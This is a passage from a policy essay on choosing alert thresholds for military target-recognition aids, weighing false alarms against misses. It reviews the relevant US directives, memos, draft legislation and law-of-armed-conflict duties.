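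A test for choosing a threshold would have to run the same crews at several settings, with targets as rare as in the field and only the feedback crews would get there. It would count accepted and rejected cues separately for true and false alerts. This is difficult at strict settings, where a crew that worked through all 1,000 scenes would see only about ten false cues. If the crew accepted seven of them, its underlying rate of accepting false cues could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Testers would need to combine results from many crews, or plant extra false cues that resemble the aid's real ones and accept that this makes the alerts less trustworthy than they would be in use.

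### Arguments for leaning each way

One argument for false-alarm-prone aids is that people can correct a false alarm by looking, but can correct a miss only if they are already searching, and busy people search less. In the combined tank analysis, gunners found fewer enemies with the miss-prone aid. Wickens and Colcombe also found that a lower threshold improved both accuracy and performance on the concurrent task.

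But looking takes effort, and people do it worse as false alarms accumulate, as the busy Illinois pilots and the Fort Belvoir tank searchers did. Colcombe's dissertation, which used the same kind of traffic display as her article with Wickens, reports that aids with more false alarms harmed the concurrent task, so the evidence on that point is mixed. More importantly, Gardony and colleagues' checkpoint experiment suggests that a soldier who looks at a distant figure may still be unable to correct the aid.

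Supporters of miss-prone aids can point out that people respond quickly to alerts that are nearly always right, and that at Fort Belvoir people never did worse with some markers missing than with no markers at all. When an aid proposes attacks, a false alarm also does more harm than a miss. A missed target leaves the unit about where it would have been without the aid, while a false alarm brings an attack on someone whom nobody might otherwise have considered.

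That last point weakens if the unit stops searching because it has the aid. The scouts with headset cues often overlooked a device near a marked tank, and a unit that expected its recogniser to find enemies might send out fewer patrols. Each alert from a strict aid can also be more dangerous, as the invented acceptance rates illustrate. People are least likely to question its rare false cues, because the aid has a good record and the cues look very like targets.

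The better threshold therefore depends on how people first respond to an alert. If they can look, move or take cover, the evidence favours a fairly low threshold, with the PPV kept high enough that crews keep responding. If the alert starts an attack, the threshold should be high and the check should use information that the aid did not have.

### What the rules require

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It requires weapon designs that leave the people in charge room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it sets no maximum rate of false alarms or misses. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security article, notes that the quoted phrase has no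 formal or agreed definition, and that the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment.

Much of that argument is sound. As the formula shows, a single permitted false alarm rate would be too strict in some places and too lax in others. But the Pentagon could require developers to measure and report the false alarm rate, the miss rate and users' acceptance rates at every setting soldiers may use, without requiring particular values for them.

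The directive's definition of an unintended engagement also fits aided recognition awkwardly. The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, defines the term as damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". An operator who believes a false alarm intends to hit the object in his sights but is wrong about what it is, and whether the definition covers that mistake is open to interpretation.

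The directive covers only weapon systems. A recogniser built into a gunner's sight is part of a weapon, but software that lists targets for officers to approve may not be part of one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile, and that the definition should extend to the software that selects targets.

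The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. The memorandum defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", which leaves others to decide what performance is required. It also orders standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, but does not mention false alarms, misses or a limit on either.

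Congress may write the existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require such judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft does not specify what that judgment would look like, though it would make the department report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. Incident reports would give outsiders some of the feedback that users of these aids often lack, but the provision as NOTUS describes it concerns fully autonomous weapons.

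ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a September 2026 memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. The memo speeds up approval of equipment but does not change the rules for firing it. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a "material change" creates new risk. If a new threshold didn't count as a material change, a service could test a system at one setting and field it at another with no further review.

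The law of armed conflict sets no numerical threshold either. Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow this law (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. It also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

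These duties apply to each attack, so an aid's average accuracy cannot satisfy them. A list can be 90% right without anyone having verified a particular name on it. The rule about doubt also implies that wrongly attacking a person is worse than wrongly sparing one, but it does not specify how much worse, which is required to use the formula. How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. A Patriot crew with a minute can do little, while an officer with access to the intelligence file could check far more than whether a target is male.

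Some projects do not follow even the voluntary guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which call for real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, the Pentagon would not learn how often soldiers accept a system's false alarms in the field.
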